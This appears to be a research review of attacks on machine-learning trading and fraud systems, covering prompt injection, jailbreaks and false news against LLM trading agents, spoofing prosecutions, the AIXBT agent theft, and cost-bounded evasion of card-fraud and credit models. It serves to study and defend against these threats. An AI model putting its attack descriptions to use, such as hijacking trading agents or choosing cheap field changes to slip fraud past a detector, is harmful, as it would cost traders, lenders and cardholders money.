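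An attempt counts as a success if the attack changes the decision to the attacker's target. To measure the financial effect, Na and colleagues replayed a $100,000 account that trades one asset, changed a single day's decision, and compared the final balances.

| Attack | Agent attacked | Success rate | Mean effect per attempt | Median effect per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | Researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
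| Jailbreak | Risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Hidden instructions | Social media analyst | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False articles | News analyst | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Reversed goal | Trader | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The jailbreak changed almost every decision it could have, but the typical success had no effect on the account, and the average attempt reduced the account's value by 0.04%. The high success rate is unsurprising because the risk manager makes the final decision and no other agent checks it. Replacing 80% of the news with false articles turned only 30.6% of eligible decisions into purchases.

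The zeros result from the trading rules. The account is always either fully invested or in cash, so an order to buy does nothing when the account is already invested, and an order to sell does nothing when it is in cash. Without an attack, the agents never chose to buy Tesla, so that account stayed in cash for the whole quarter. Every attack that changed a Tesla decision from "hold" to "sell" therefore had zero effect, even though it counted as a success.

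When a changed decision does alter the account, the account usually gains or loses the asset's return until a later decision reverses the change. Suppose the attack makes the agents sell a $100,000 position, and they buy it back the next day. The account misses a gain of about $1,000 if the price rises by 1% before then, and avoids a loss of about $1,000 if it falls by 1%. These gains and losses largely cancel out.

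Na and colleagues conclude that the success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the loss. The jailbreak succeeded often without causing a large loss, and the one-sided argument succeeded half as often but cost more. For the reversed goal, even the sign of the average result is misleading, because a few days with large gains made the average attempt profitable while the typical success lost $85.

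The dollar figures are less reliable than the conclusion. They come without margins of error, and a difference of $17 on a $100,000 account could easily be chance, so the table doesn't establish that persuasion is more harmful than a jailbreak. Each figure also averages two versions of the attack, one meant to cause purchases and one meant to cause sales, whereas a real attacker would choose one. In a falling market, forced purchases lose money and forced sales save it, so the average can be close to zero even when both effects are large.

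The backtest also leaves out several things that could change the ranking. The account can't sell short. If it could, each forced sale of Tesla would have opened a new position instead of doing nothing. The account also pays no fees, which favours attacks that cause frequent trading, and it trades only at closing prices, so the backtest excludes everything that happens during the day. Na and colleagues accept that these simplifications affect the size of the losses but say comparisons between attacks remain valid. That is doubtful for short selling and fees, because both would affect some attacks more than others. The study can't measure the attacker's gain, because the attacker has no account and the recorded prices don't respond to the victim's orders.

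### When majority voting helped

In a second experiment, Na and colleagues used three analysts, who study the market, social media and news, and attacked one at a time. They compared four ways of turning the analysts' reports into a decision. The table shows success rates with GPT-4.1.

| Arrangement | Sales: false articles | Sales: hidden instructions | Sales: reversed goal | Purchases: false articles | Purchases: hidden instructions | Purchases: reversed goal |
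|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 44.2% | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| Analysts revise their reports, then a decision | 1.7% | 4.1% | 7.4% | 14.2% | 28.1% | 45.1% |
| Reports passed along a chain | 5.2% | 10.5% | 24.0% | 41.6% | 44.8% | 57.8% |
| One agent reads all the reports | 5.6% | 21.0% | 55.7% | 23.6% | 33.2% | 61.6% |

Voting almost completely prevented forced sales, because the other two analysts rarely voted to sell and so outvoted the corrupted one. It gave much less protection against forced purchases. On 44.6% of the days that the attacker could have affected, at least one uncorrupted analyst was already voting to buy, so one corrupted vote was enough for a majority. False articles succeeded at almost exactly that rate. When the attacker corrupted two analysts, the success rate for false articles and hidden instructions rose to 68.7%.

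Voting therefore helps when the honest analysts agree on something other than the attacker's target. Whether it helps also depends on the model. With Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, voting had the lowest attack success rate only for false articles.

Na and colleagues also devised a score that predicts how much of a false signal survives,

score = (1 − v) / (1 + k),

where k is the number of extra stages that the reports pass through before the decision, and v is 1 if the analysts vote and 0 otherwise. The score correlates strongly with the average success rates, at 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3, but each correlation rests on only four arrangements, and the researchers chose the formula after seeing the results. Across 240 individual runs, the rank correlation is 0.18. That is too weak for an operator to rely on when choosing an arrangement.

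Having one agent read everything was often the most vulnerable arrangement here, but an aggregator gave the best protection in Wang and Saxena's test, perhaps because it left the decision to a separate trader.

Na and colleagues also kept up the attacks aimed at purchases throughout the quarter. The next table shows how many percentage points better or worse the account did than buying and holding the asset.

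| Arrangement | No attack | False articles | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Analysts revise their reports | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
| Reports passed along a chain | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |
| One agent reads all the reports | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |

A sustained attack cost the voting system about 12 points, or $12,000 on a $100,000 account, although changing a single decision in the earlier experiment typically cost nothing. This was probably because the voting system hardly traded. Without an attack, it chose to buy on only 11 of 305 occasions and kept most of its money in cash, which did better than owning the asset while its price fell. The attack made it buy, and because it almost never sold, it then performed like an account that buys and holds the asset. In a quarter when prices rose, the same attack would probably have made the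 victim money.

The two tables also qualify the claim that success rates are uninformative about losses. For false articles meant to prompt purchases, the arrangements rank in the same order by success rate and by points lost. For hidden instructions, the two rankings differ, because the arrangement with the lowest success rate lost the second most points. Four arrangements are too few for a firm conclusion, but success rates may be more informative about losses when the arrangements are compared under the same attack, in the same direction and over the same market period.

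### Changed decisions as a safety measure

Wang and Saxena argue that safety testers have a reason to count changed decisions instead of dollars, because the same attack can lose the victim money in one quarter and earn it money in the next. They still consider a campaign a hijacking when the victim profits, as the average victim did from their campaign of false good news.

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) added invented social media posts to the input of a team of agents trading Apple shares in November 2021. Posts that were randomly positive or negative raised the team's return by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points, so a tester who measured only returns would conclude that these posts improved the system. Posts that were always negative lowered the return by 0.6 to 4.4 points. Apple's share price rose by about a tenth that month, so agents persuaded to avoid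 the stock missed gains. In a month when the price fell, the negative posts might have saved them money.

The argument is sound about control, but success rates also depend on the sample period. Without an attack, the agents tested by Na and colleagues chose to sell Tesla on 45 of 61 days, leaving few days when an attacker could force a sale. Different prices would have changed those decisions and the success rate. The count of successful attacks also includes changes that can't affect the account, such as an order to sell shares it doesn't own.

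A tester could avoid both problems by measuring how much the attack changes what the account owns, and for how long. If an attack forces the account to buy $100,000 of shares and it keeps them for three days, that is a serious loss of control whichever way the price moves, and a 5% fall would cost $5,000. An instruction to buy sent to an account that is already fully invested would score zero.

None of these measures shows whether someone would attack for money. A profit calculation also doesn't cover every attacker, since a saboteur may be willing to lose money to harm a rival.

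### What a profit-based evaluation must report

A study that claims an attack is profitable must track the attacker's trading account from the first purchase to the last sale, including the cost of failed attempts. It should state the size of the position, when the attacker opened it, the capital it required and what the attacker would have earned without the attack. That last figure determines whether the spread counts as a cost. Some research on attacks against fraud and credit models already compares the attacker's gain with the cost of each change.

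The study should also state how it assumes prices respond to the victim's trades and to any decoys, and repeat the calculation with weaker responses. For the penalty, the break-even probability, which was 0.04% in the example, is more useful than a single guess because readers can compare it with their own view of enforcement. The victim's loss and the effect on other traders belong in separate columns.

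A report of the attacker's average profit should also include how much the results vary. If the price typically moves by 0.5% for ordinary reasons while the attacker holds the $500,000 position, each attempt gains or loses about $2,500 by chance. It would take about 160 attempts for the average profit of $400 before penalties to be twice its standard error. By then, at a 0.1% risk per attempt, the attacker would have had about a one in seven chance of a $1 million penalty.

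## What real attackers have done and what it cost them

The one-in-1,000 risk of a penalty in that example was an assumption. Spoofing prosecutions provide real figures for the size of attackers' orders, how long the attackers continued before being stopped, and what they paid afterwards.

### Two spoofing cases

Navinder Sarao traded from London, partly from his home. He dealt mostly in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he placed thousands of decoy orders between January 2009 and April 2014. One of his programs typically kept five sell orders a few price steps above the best selling price. When that price moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. Another program added one contract to an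 order whenever someone joined the queue behind it, which sent the order to the back. He also placed 2,000-contract orders by hand, the largest the exchange accepted, and cancelled most of them within two seconds.

| Method | Times used | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sell orders that follow the price | 3,653 | $9.67 million |
| Orders that return to the back of the queue | 758 | $1.32 million |
| Orders for 2,000 contracts | 802 | $1.88 million |

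The average profit was about $2,500 each time. None of these methods required any knowledge of how other traders' programs worked.

The other case involved two trading desks at JPMorgan. The CFTC (2020) found that from at least 2008 to 2016 the bank's traders, including the heads of both desks, placed hundreds of thousands of decoy orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures. Fortune (2020) reported that 15 traders were involved. The bank agreed to pay $920 million, made up of a $436 million penalty, $312 million in compensation and $172 million in surrendered profits. Prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges for three years.

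The compensation was 1.8 times the profits, so this is a real case of victims losing more than the attacker gained. Other traders may have received the difference, or the authorities may have calculated the two figures differently.

Both cases involved much larger orders than the experiments allowed. One morning in March 2014, Sarao placed five sell orders with a combined face value of $140 million, 1,400 times the limit that Goldblum and colleagues gave their attacker. He put up far less money, because futures traders deposit only a fraction of a contract's face value. On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, the orders from his price-following program averaged more than 20% of the sell side of the book, whereas the successful computed attacks on Ford and General Electric used less than 1% of the book.

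Such conspicuous trading still went on for years. JPMorgan didn't stop the spoofing despite alerts from its own surveillance system, inquiries from the exchange and the CFTC, and an allegation of misconduct from one of its traders. In May 2014, Sarao falsely claimed in a questionnaire from the UK regulator that he rarely placed orders that followed the price. He continued to spoof until April 2015, according to the CFTC (2016), whose findings end four days before British police arrested him.

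### What the penalties imply

The CFTC asked the court to impose more than $38 million in sanctions on Sarao, about three times his admitted profit, and to ban him from trading for life. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he spent four months in a London jail and was then sentenced to only one year's home detention because he had helped the government identify other market cheats. The government was still trying to collect money in December 2023, when the court issued a preliminary order to seize another $570,557, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*.

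According to the plea agreement, Sarao used the three methods 5,213 times. If each use had carried the one-in-1,000 risk assumed earlier, he would have had only about a 0.5% chance of reaching that number without being stopped. A risk of one in 5,000 fits his case better, and the CFTC's count of tens of thousands of attempts would imply an even lower one. At one in 5,000, the attacker in the earlier example would make $200 per attempt instead of losing $600. But that example assumed a penalty of $1 million, and Sarao's sanctions were 38 times as large.

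Treating the penalty as a cost of the whole campaign may be more realistic. On these figures, spoofing would have been profitable on average if the authorities had less than about a 34% chance of ever catching Sarao, or a 19% chance of catching JPMorgan. The calculation leaves out prison, trading bans and legal fees. Neither case shows the actual chance of being caught, because court records don't include spoofers who were never caught. Surveillance has probably improved since then.

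### Whether the victims used learned models

The plea agreement refers to Sarao's victims only as "other market participants", and the U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. Agrees To Pay $920 Million* uses the same phrase. Prosecutors had to prove that the traders intended to cancel their orders, regardless of whether the victims were people, programs with fixed rules or learned models. These cases are therefore evidence that false orders can mislead market participants, but not that anyone has deliberately attacked a machine-learning model.

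A spoofer today would be more likely to mislead machine-learning models than the spoofers in the two earlier campaigns were, whether or not that was the aim. In 2023, well after both campaigns, the Dutch markets regulator (AFM) studied four large proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money). *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that 80% to 100% of these firms' algorithms for widely traded instruments, such as futures and shares, relied on machine learning. In the AFM's survey of 323 Dutch institutions, *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), proprietary traders again reported using AI to predict prices.

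### The Associated Press hoax

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account reported that there had been explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. US share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as fast once the agency and the White House denied the story. KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

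Accounts differ on whether a program or a person sold first. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, wrote that a program searching for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" set off the fall, though regulators had not identified the firm. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reported that Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, found that high-frequency firms took 15 seconds to react. Since most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds, Hunsader concluded that people made the first trades and programs followed the falling price. The delay is good evidence against a fast news-reading program at the largest firms but doesn't rule out a slower one elsewhere. Even if Rogow is right, the program matched keywords, so the hoax is weak evidence about learned models.

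The attackers needed access to the account but no trading capital. In 2016 US prosecutors charged two members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, over a hacking campaign that included the tweet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*, the group obtained passwords by sending deceptive emails to chosen targets. The charges included a terrorism hoax and computer offences, but not trading on the fall. Both men were believed to be in Syria, out of reach of US courts.

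The attackers broke into a news agency's account and posted a false tweet, but they did not break into any trading system. An attacker who could only post from an ordinary account, like the one in Wang and Saxena's experiment, might not have had the same effect. Someone who knew about the tweet in advance and held a $500,000 short position could have made up to $5,000 on a 1% fall, five times the gain in the earlier example.

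### AIXBT and the theft of an agent's funds

AIXBT is an X account that comments on cryptocurrency markets and presents itself as an AI agent. In March 2025 it sent an attacker 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports two conflicting explanations. The account posted that it "got baited". A person who works on the project replied that nobody had tricked the agent, and that a hacker had entered a private dashboard and queued two replies that caused the transfer.

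The project's explanation, which blamed its dashboard, is more credible than the agent's own. A language model's statement about why it did something isn't a record of what happened, and this one also gave the wrong amount, 30 ether. However, the project had a reason to blame the dashboard, since users would worry more about an agent that strangers could trick by posting. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* noted that no detailed technical account was available at the time.

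If the project's explanation is right, the theft resembles the attacks Yan and colleagues tested, in which the attacker was already inside the trading system. In that case, we can learn little from it about resistance to misleading news, and training the model to doubt false reports wouldn't have helped. Limiting the size of transfers or requiring a second person to approve them would have reduced the loss under either explanation.

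### Warnings from 2026

According to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight*, the AFM believes that false information can now move markets, partly because trading algorithms process news faster. Its example is a scheme in which promoters used social media and fake analyst videos to promote Chinese investments listed on Nasdaq, then sold after the price soared. The scheme targeted individual investors around the world, so it supports the assumption that attackers can make money from false information, but not that they are aiming it at trading programs.

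### Why attackers might not compute anything

Sarao's simple methods fit *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which argues more broadly that attackers usually get what they want through easy tricks and so have little reason to use the techniques that researchers study.

One case study describes how Facebook stops spam. A spammer has to pass checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before a model judges the post's content. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which check was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. An experiment that attacks only the content model leaves out most of what the spammer has to overcome.

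The researchers also looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 a security company's detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. They examined about 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have altered to mislead the detector. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping images (20). None of these 100 pages appeared to require calculating gradients.

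This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that computed attacks are rare. The researchers saw only pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed any attack that made it confident a page was harmless. They also concede that the only sure way to know whether a page was a computed attack is to ask the attacker.

In a third case, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest queries, but it had two people and finished on day 42, while the person who used 608 worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners spent part of that time waiting to see what others did, so the difference in effort is smaller than the dates suggest. Even so, measuring an attacker's effort only by queries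 can rank attacks in the wrong order.

Apruzzese and colleagues then reviewed the 88 papers on machine-learning attacks and defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% considered only neural networks, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a real system, and 27% never mentioned cost. With so few tests on real systems, the papers can't show how often an attack would work against one.

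### Access and ordinary controls

In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% of respondents worked on a system where outsiders could obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. By comparison, 34.6% worked on a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a black-box attack.

An attack that needs 1,000 queries would have been possible against about 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100 against about 29%, which is only a few more targets. An attack that needs only a handful could also reach up to another 15.5% of the systems, those that allowed fewer than 100 queries. Another 7.4% of respondents said that outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs, much like someone placing orders in a market.

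These figures can't be applied directly to trading. Only 4.8% of the participants, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance. The survey also took place in 2023, before brokers offered agents that read public posts, and it covered only access that the participants knew about.

Where attacks are unlikely, making a model robust may cost more than it saves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most applications have no immediate need for it, because attacks are improbable or a control outside the model works better. An earlier version, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), includes a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that attackers have altered. If every attack works on the ordinary model, none works on the robust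 one, and all errors cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if

z < pA.

A model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs should give up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

The retraining that Nehemya and colleagues tested lowered accuracy by about ten points, so it would be worthwhile only if attackers altered more than about one input in seven. If an error caused by an attack were ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold would be about one in 60. Both thresholds are underestimates, because retraining stopped only about half of the attack's effect.

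Raff and colleagues recommend controls such as restricting who can submit inputs, checking a random sample of decisions by hand, and replacing models regularly. In one of their eight cases, fraudsters used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a face recognition check at a Chinese tax office and took $77 million. Registering people in person would have prevented much of this fraud without a more robust model.

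Raff and colleagues make an exception to their advice for banks and other financial institutions, which they consider to be at special risk because a successful attack could be so rewarding. They also expect computed attacks to become more attractive to criminals as easier routes close. A trading firm should therefore at least investigate whether it needs a robust model. It could still begin with a second data feed or a limit on positions, which would also protect it from ordinary faults.

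### Why the record may be incomplete

Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". There may be so few because attacks are rare or because victims seldom recognise them. If victims had a 1% chance of recognising and reporting each attack, there would be a 37% chance that 100 attacks produced no reports.

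The record of attacks is likely to have gaps for reasons specific to trading. A model that is right only slightly more often than chance makes many errors, so a few more would attract little attention. A firm that discovered an attack might keep quiet to avoid revealing its strategy. An exchange that noticed suspicious orders could treat them as ordinary spoofing without anyone asking how the trader had chosen them.

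Simple methods may also become less attractive. Sarao could fill a fifth of one side of the order book, but an exchange with better surveillance might stop such a trader within days. Computed orders can be far smaller, so their main advantage to a criminal could be that they are harder to notice.

Cheap AI tools may remove another obstacle, the expense of programming an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than calculating an adversarial example. AI agents can now do much of that programming. Attackers still need trading capital and knowledge of the features the victim's model uses, and they face the same penalty, so cheaper development doesn't necessarily make an attack profitable. Exchanges can also use these tools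 to look for manipulation.

### Which budgets have support

| Assumption in the experiments | Support from recorded conduct | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| At most $100,000 in orders | Too low for a professional spoofer; Sarao's decoys had a face value of $1 million or more | Deposits and account balances in spoofing cases |
| Orders below 1% of the book | Sarao observed no such limit, but a spoofer might have to now | Order sizes in recent cases, including those that exchanges investigated and dropped |
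| Full knowledge of the model | Rare in the survey, and unnecessary in both spoofing cases | Reports of thefts that state whether the thief took a model |
| Many queries | Realistic for some open services; a guess for markets | Test trades against a consenting firm's live model |
| Control of a price feed | A guess; none of these cases involved one | Comparisons of brokers' records with exchange prices |
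| False text that reaches an agent | Partial; the 2013 hoax moved prices, but from a stolen account | Logs of what agents received before unusual trades |
| A known chance of punishment | A guess; only the size of some penalties is known | Random audits of trading records for spoofing that nobody had noticed |

The hardest assumption to check is that attackers compute their perturbations. Exchanges know which account placed each order, so they could test convicted spoofers' decoy orders on several standard forecasting models. If the decoys changed the forecasts much more often than other orders of the same size and similar distance from the best price, the spoofers had probably chosen them for their effect on models. The test couldn't distinguish a gradient calculation from years of trial and error, but that difference would matter less than the size of the effect to a firm deciding how to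 test its own model.

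## The same attacker limits in fraud, credit, malware and intrusion detection

A card thief, a dishonest loan applicant and a malware author must, like a spoofer, get an input past a model. They are limited in what they can change, how much they can spend, what they know about the model and what they can learn from its outputs. The table compares these limits with those in trading.

| System | Permitted changes | Money | Knowledge | Queries | Profit |
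|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading model | Orders in whole shares; public text | Capital and trading losses | Public data, secret model | Answers hidden among other trades | Needs a position and a price move |
| Card-fraud detector | Amount, device, email, card; not the card's history | Stolen cards | Private data, secret model | Approved or declined, until the bank blocks the card | Value of the purchase |
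| Credit model | Some application fields; new purchases | Documents, phone numbers | Private data, secret model | Approved or refused | The loan, if never repaid |
| Malware filter | Bytes the file doesn't need | Almost nothing per change | Sometimes a published model | Delivered or blocked | Depends on the victims |
| Intrusion detector | Packets sent, but not the replies | Little per packet | Private data, secret model | Usually none | Depends on what the intruder gains |

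Every limit on an attacker in trading has a counterpart in other fields, but how much it restricts the attacker varies. Financial cost, for example, restricts a card thief but hardly restricts someone altering bytes in a file.

### Permitted changes in network traffic

An intrusion detector monitors a network and alerts its administrators to suspicious traffic. It usually summarises each connection as a list of features, such as its duration, the number of packets and their average size. Most researchers attack the detector by changing these features directly. An outsider can't do that, because the detector calculates the features from the packets the outsider sends.

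elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain why the difference matters. Many features depend on one another. If a connection has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, the average packet has 500 bytes, and no real traffic could lower the average to 400 without changing one of the other two numbers. Other features describe the replies, which come from the target's computer. The altered packets must also still reach their destination and do the harm the attacker intended.

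In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks break such rules. They ran seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark of network traffic, and discarded altered records that were inconsistent, such as those that used two protocols at once. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were inconsistent. Without them, most of the attacks were between 52% and 99.8% less severe.

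This is good evidence that attacks designed for images mostly produce impossible traffic. It is weaker evidence that the detectors are safe, because Grini and colleagues filtered the results after each attack had finished, and an attacker who searched only among valid records might find more that work. Some of the remaining records may also be impossible, since nobody sent them over a network. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) acknowledges these constraints on traffic but still describes practical evasion as achievable, citing large losses of accuracy.

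elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed three published attacks that alter real packets and found a drawback in each. Adding random padding can make malicious traffic easier to detect. Inferring the detector's reaction from response times is unreliable, because those times also depend on how busy the network is. The third attack uses a substitute model trained on half of the target's own training data, which an outsider would be unlikely to have. In their own experiment, elShehaby and Matrawy also found that daily retraining restored accuracy to above 90% against perturbations computed a day earlier.

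The restriction is looser for some other systems. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that someone who builds a phishing page directly controls most features of its web address. In trading, Goldblum and colleagues had their attacker choose orders, and the rules of a simulated market then determined the model's input. Testing an intrusion detector would require a similar step that turns packets into features.

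### A price for every change

Banks and lenders mostly use tabular data, which consist of separate fields such as amount, device and income. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that limits based on visual similarity make little sense for such data. Nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change, and a thief cares only about how much the switch costs.

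Their cost-bounded attacker can make any feasible set of changes that satisfies

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ ε,

where x is the original record, x′ is the altered one, cᵢ is the price of changing field i, and ε is the budget. This resembles the limit on capital in the order-book experiments, except that the attacker doesn't get the money back.

Kireev and colleagues estimated prices for two financial datasets, partly from illegal online markets.

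| Dataset | Field | Price of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Device type | $0.10 |
| Card payments | Email domain | $0.20 |
| Card payments | Type of card | $20 |
| Home loans | Day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Home loans | Income | $1 for each extra dollar |
| Home loans | Phone details | $10 |
| Home loans | Occupation, or ownership of a car or home | $100 |
| Home loans | Education or family status | $1,000 |
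| Home loans | Outside credit score | $10,000 per step |

Halving the distance between a credit score and the maximum of 1 costs $10,000. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs that much, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.875 costs $20,000. Kireev and colleagues describe several of these prices as examples, so the method is more reliable than the dollar results.

To find cheap changes, the attack searches a graph in which each point is a possible record and two points are connected if their records differ in one field. Starting from the original record, it calculates at each step how far each available change would move the model's score, divides that by the change's price, and picks the change with the highest result.

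Suppose a model gives a payment a 60% probability of fraud and blocks anything above 50%. Changing the device lowers the probability by 6 points for $0.10, changing the email domain lowers it by 8 points for $0.20, and changing the card lowers it by 30 points for $20. The search changes the device first because that gives the most points per dollar, then the email domain. These two changes cost the attacker $0.30 and lower the probability to 46%, so the bank accepts the payment. An attacker limited by the number of changed fields would have changed only the card, which costs 67 times as much.

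The search is greedy, meaning that it never goes back to try a different route. It still usually found the cheapest successful change, but a few very expensive exceptions raised its average cost to 1.8 times the minimum.

### Spending in proportion to the gain

A fixed budget ignores the fact that a thief would spend more to steal $2,000 than to steal $10. Kireev and colleagues therefore define a utility-bounded attacker, who goes ahead only if

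g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where g(x) is the gain from a successful attack and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. Penalties, which can decide whether a trading attack pays, enter only if the tester subtracts them from the gain.

They tested both attackers on about 600,000 card payments, 300,000 home-loan applications and 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of which were bots. The table shows the share of correct classifications that the attack changed, averaged over three types of model.

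| Limit on spending | Card payments | Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed budget ($10 for cards, $1,000 for Twitter) | 45% | 80% |
| Higher fixed budget ($30 for cards, $10,000 for Twitter) | 57% | 85% |
| No more than the gain | 56% | 22% |
| No limit | 68% | 87% |

On Twitter, most of the possible attacks were not worth their cost, so a tester who reported only the 87% would have greatly exaggerated the threat from someone seeking a profit. The 22% assumes that each of an account's followers is worth a dollar, and a lower value would reduce it further.

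For card payments, limiting the attacker's spending to the gain made almost no difference, because most of the useful changes cost little. The 68% figure is doubtful because all three changes together cost $20.30, so an attacker with $30 could already make every change that an attacker with no limit could. Wider versions of the search, with no limit on spending, succeeded about 56% of the time.

A successful attack on TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, earned an average of $125 on the card payments. The reported profits on home loans were far higher, at $400,000 to $600,000, because Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as the gain. This measure fits a fraudster who plans to keep the money, but an applicant who lies about income and repays the loan gains much less.

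### Protecting the wrong payments

Kireev and colleagues also trained models to resist each attacker by adding altered records during training. The graph search was too slow for this, so they used a faster gradient method that allows partial changes, such as a device that is half Android and half iPhone. The cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every record, while the utility-bounded attacker's budget is g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative.

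With a budget of $10 for every payment, the model learns to resist a change of device or email. It doesn't learn to resist a change of card, which costs $20, even though a thief would spend that much to steal $2,000. Raising the budget to $30 covers this case, but it also trains the model to rely less on card type for a $10 payment, where no thief would pay $20 to change it. Card type helps identify fraud, so the model loses accuracy to guard against an unprofitable attack. A budget tied to the gain avoids this by allowing up to $10 of changes on the small payment and up to $2,000 on the large one.

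The experiments partly support this argument. On card payments, training with a fixed budget helped against the profit-seeking attacker, but the $30 budget lowered accuracy so much that removing the three changeable fields would have been better. On home loans, fixed-budget training gave little protection, and in some settings the attacker's average profit rose. Training based on the attacker's gain worked better. Even when it defended only against attackers who wanted a profit of $1 million, it cut the success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

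Kireev and colleagues average the profit over successful attacks only, so the rise in average profit doesn't prove that the training made the lender worse off. If attacks worth $10 and $2,000 both succeed, the average is $1,005. If training stops the $10 attack, the average rises to $2,000 although the total loss has fallen. The total loss would be a better measure for a lender.

Their comparison with simply removing the changeable fields is useful to anyone considering a defence.

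| Dataset | Accuracy with all fields | Accuracy without changeable fields |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

For Twitter accounts, removing the fields barely reduces the model's advantage over guessing and leaves this attacker with nothing to change. For home loans, it removes about two-thirds of that advantage. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) compared about 2,200 configurations of an intrusion detector and found that networks with fewer layers and features generally resisted attack better, although the smallest set of features was not always the best.

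Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that a defender has to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and gains. They mostly assume the attacker can't change the gain, but a card thief usually chooses the payment amount. When they dropped this assumption, training based on the gain still helped, but models trained to stop less ambitious attackers were no longer consistently safer.

### How many attempts a card thief can afford

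The graph search needs the model's score for every change it considers, but a card thief sees only whether the bank approves the payment. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic thief. It divides a payment's fields into those the thief controls, such as the amount, those the thief knows but can't change, such as the card number, and those the thief can't see, such as the card's past purchases.

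A card thief can't practise first, because every payment that tests the fraud detector is also an attempted theft, and the bank may respond by blocking the card. The thief therefore has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating one that has worked. The payments don't have to look normal to a person, since investigators check only the few that the system marks as most suspicious.

Combining this thief with Kireev and colleagues' prices gives a simple case. The thief pays $20 for a stolen card and $0.30 for a new device type and email domain before each attempt. Assume that each attempt has a 5% chance of approval, that attempts are independent, and that the thief stops after one success. The expected profit per card is

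N(sG − 0.30) − 20,

where s is the chance of approval, G is the amount of the payment and N is the average number of attempts before the thief succeeds or the bank blocks the card. N is 1 if the bank blocks a card after one declined payment, 2.85 after three and 8.03 after ten.

| Payment | Blocked after 1 decline | Blocked after 3 | Blocked after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$18 | −$14 | −$2 |
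| $200 | −$10 | +$8 | +$58 |
| $2,000 | +$80 | +$264 | +$780 |

For a $200 payment, the blocking rule determines whether the theft is profitable, even though the model is equally accurate in all three columns. Testing the model alone would not reveal this. However, stricter blocking also declines more payments from honest customers.

The case also shows that a bank needs the most accurate model for larger payments. If the bank blocks cards after one decline, the thief breaks even when the model lets through 41% of $50 payments, but only 1% of $2,000 payments.

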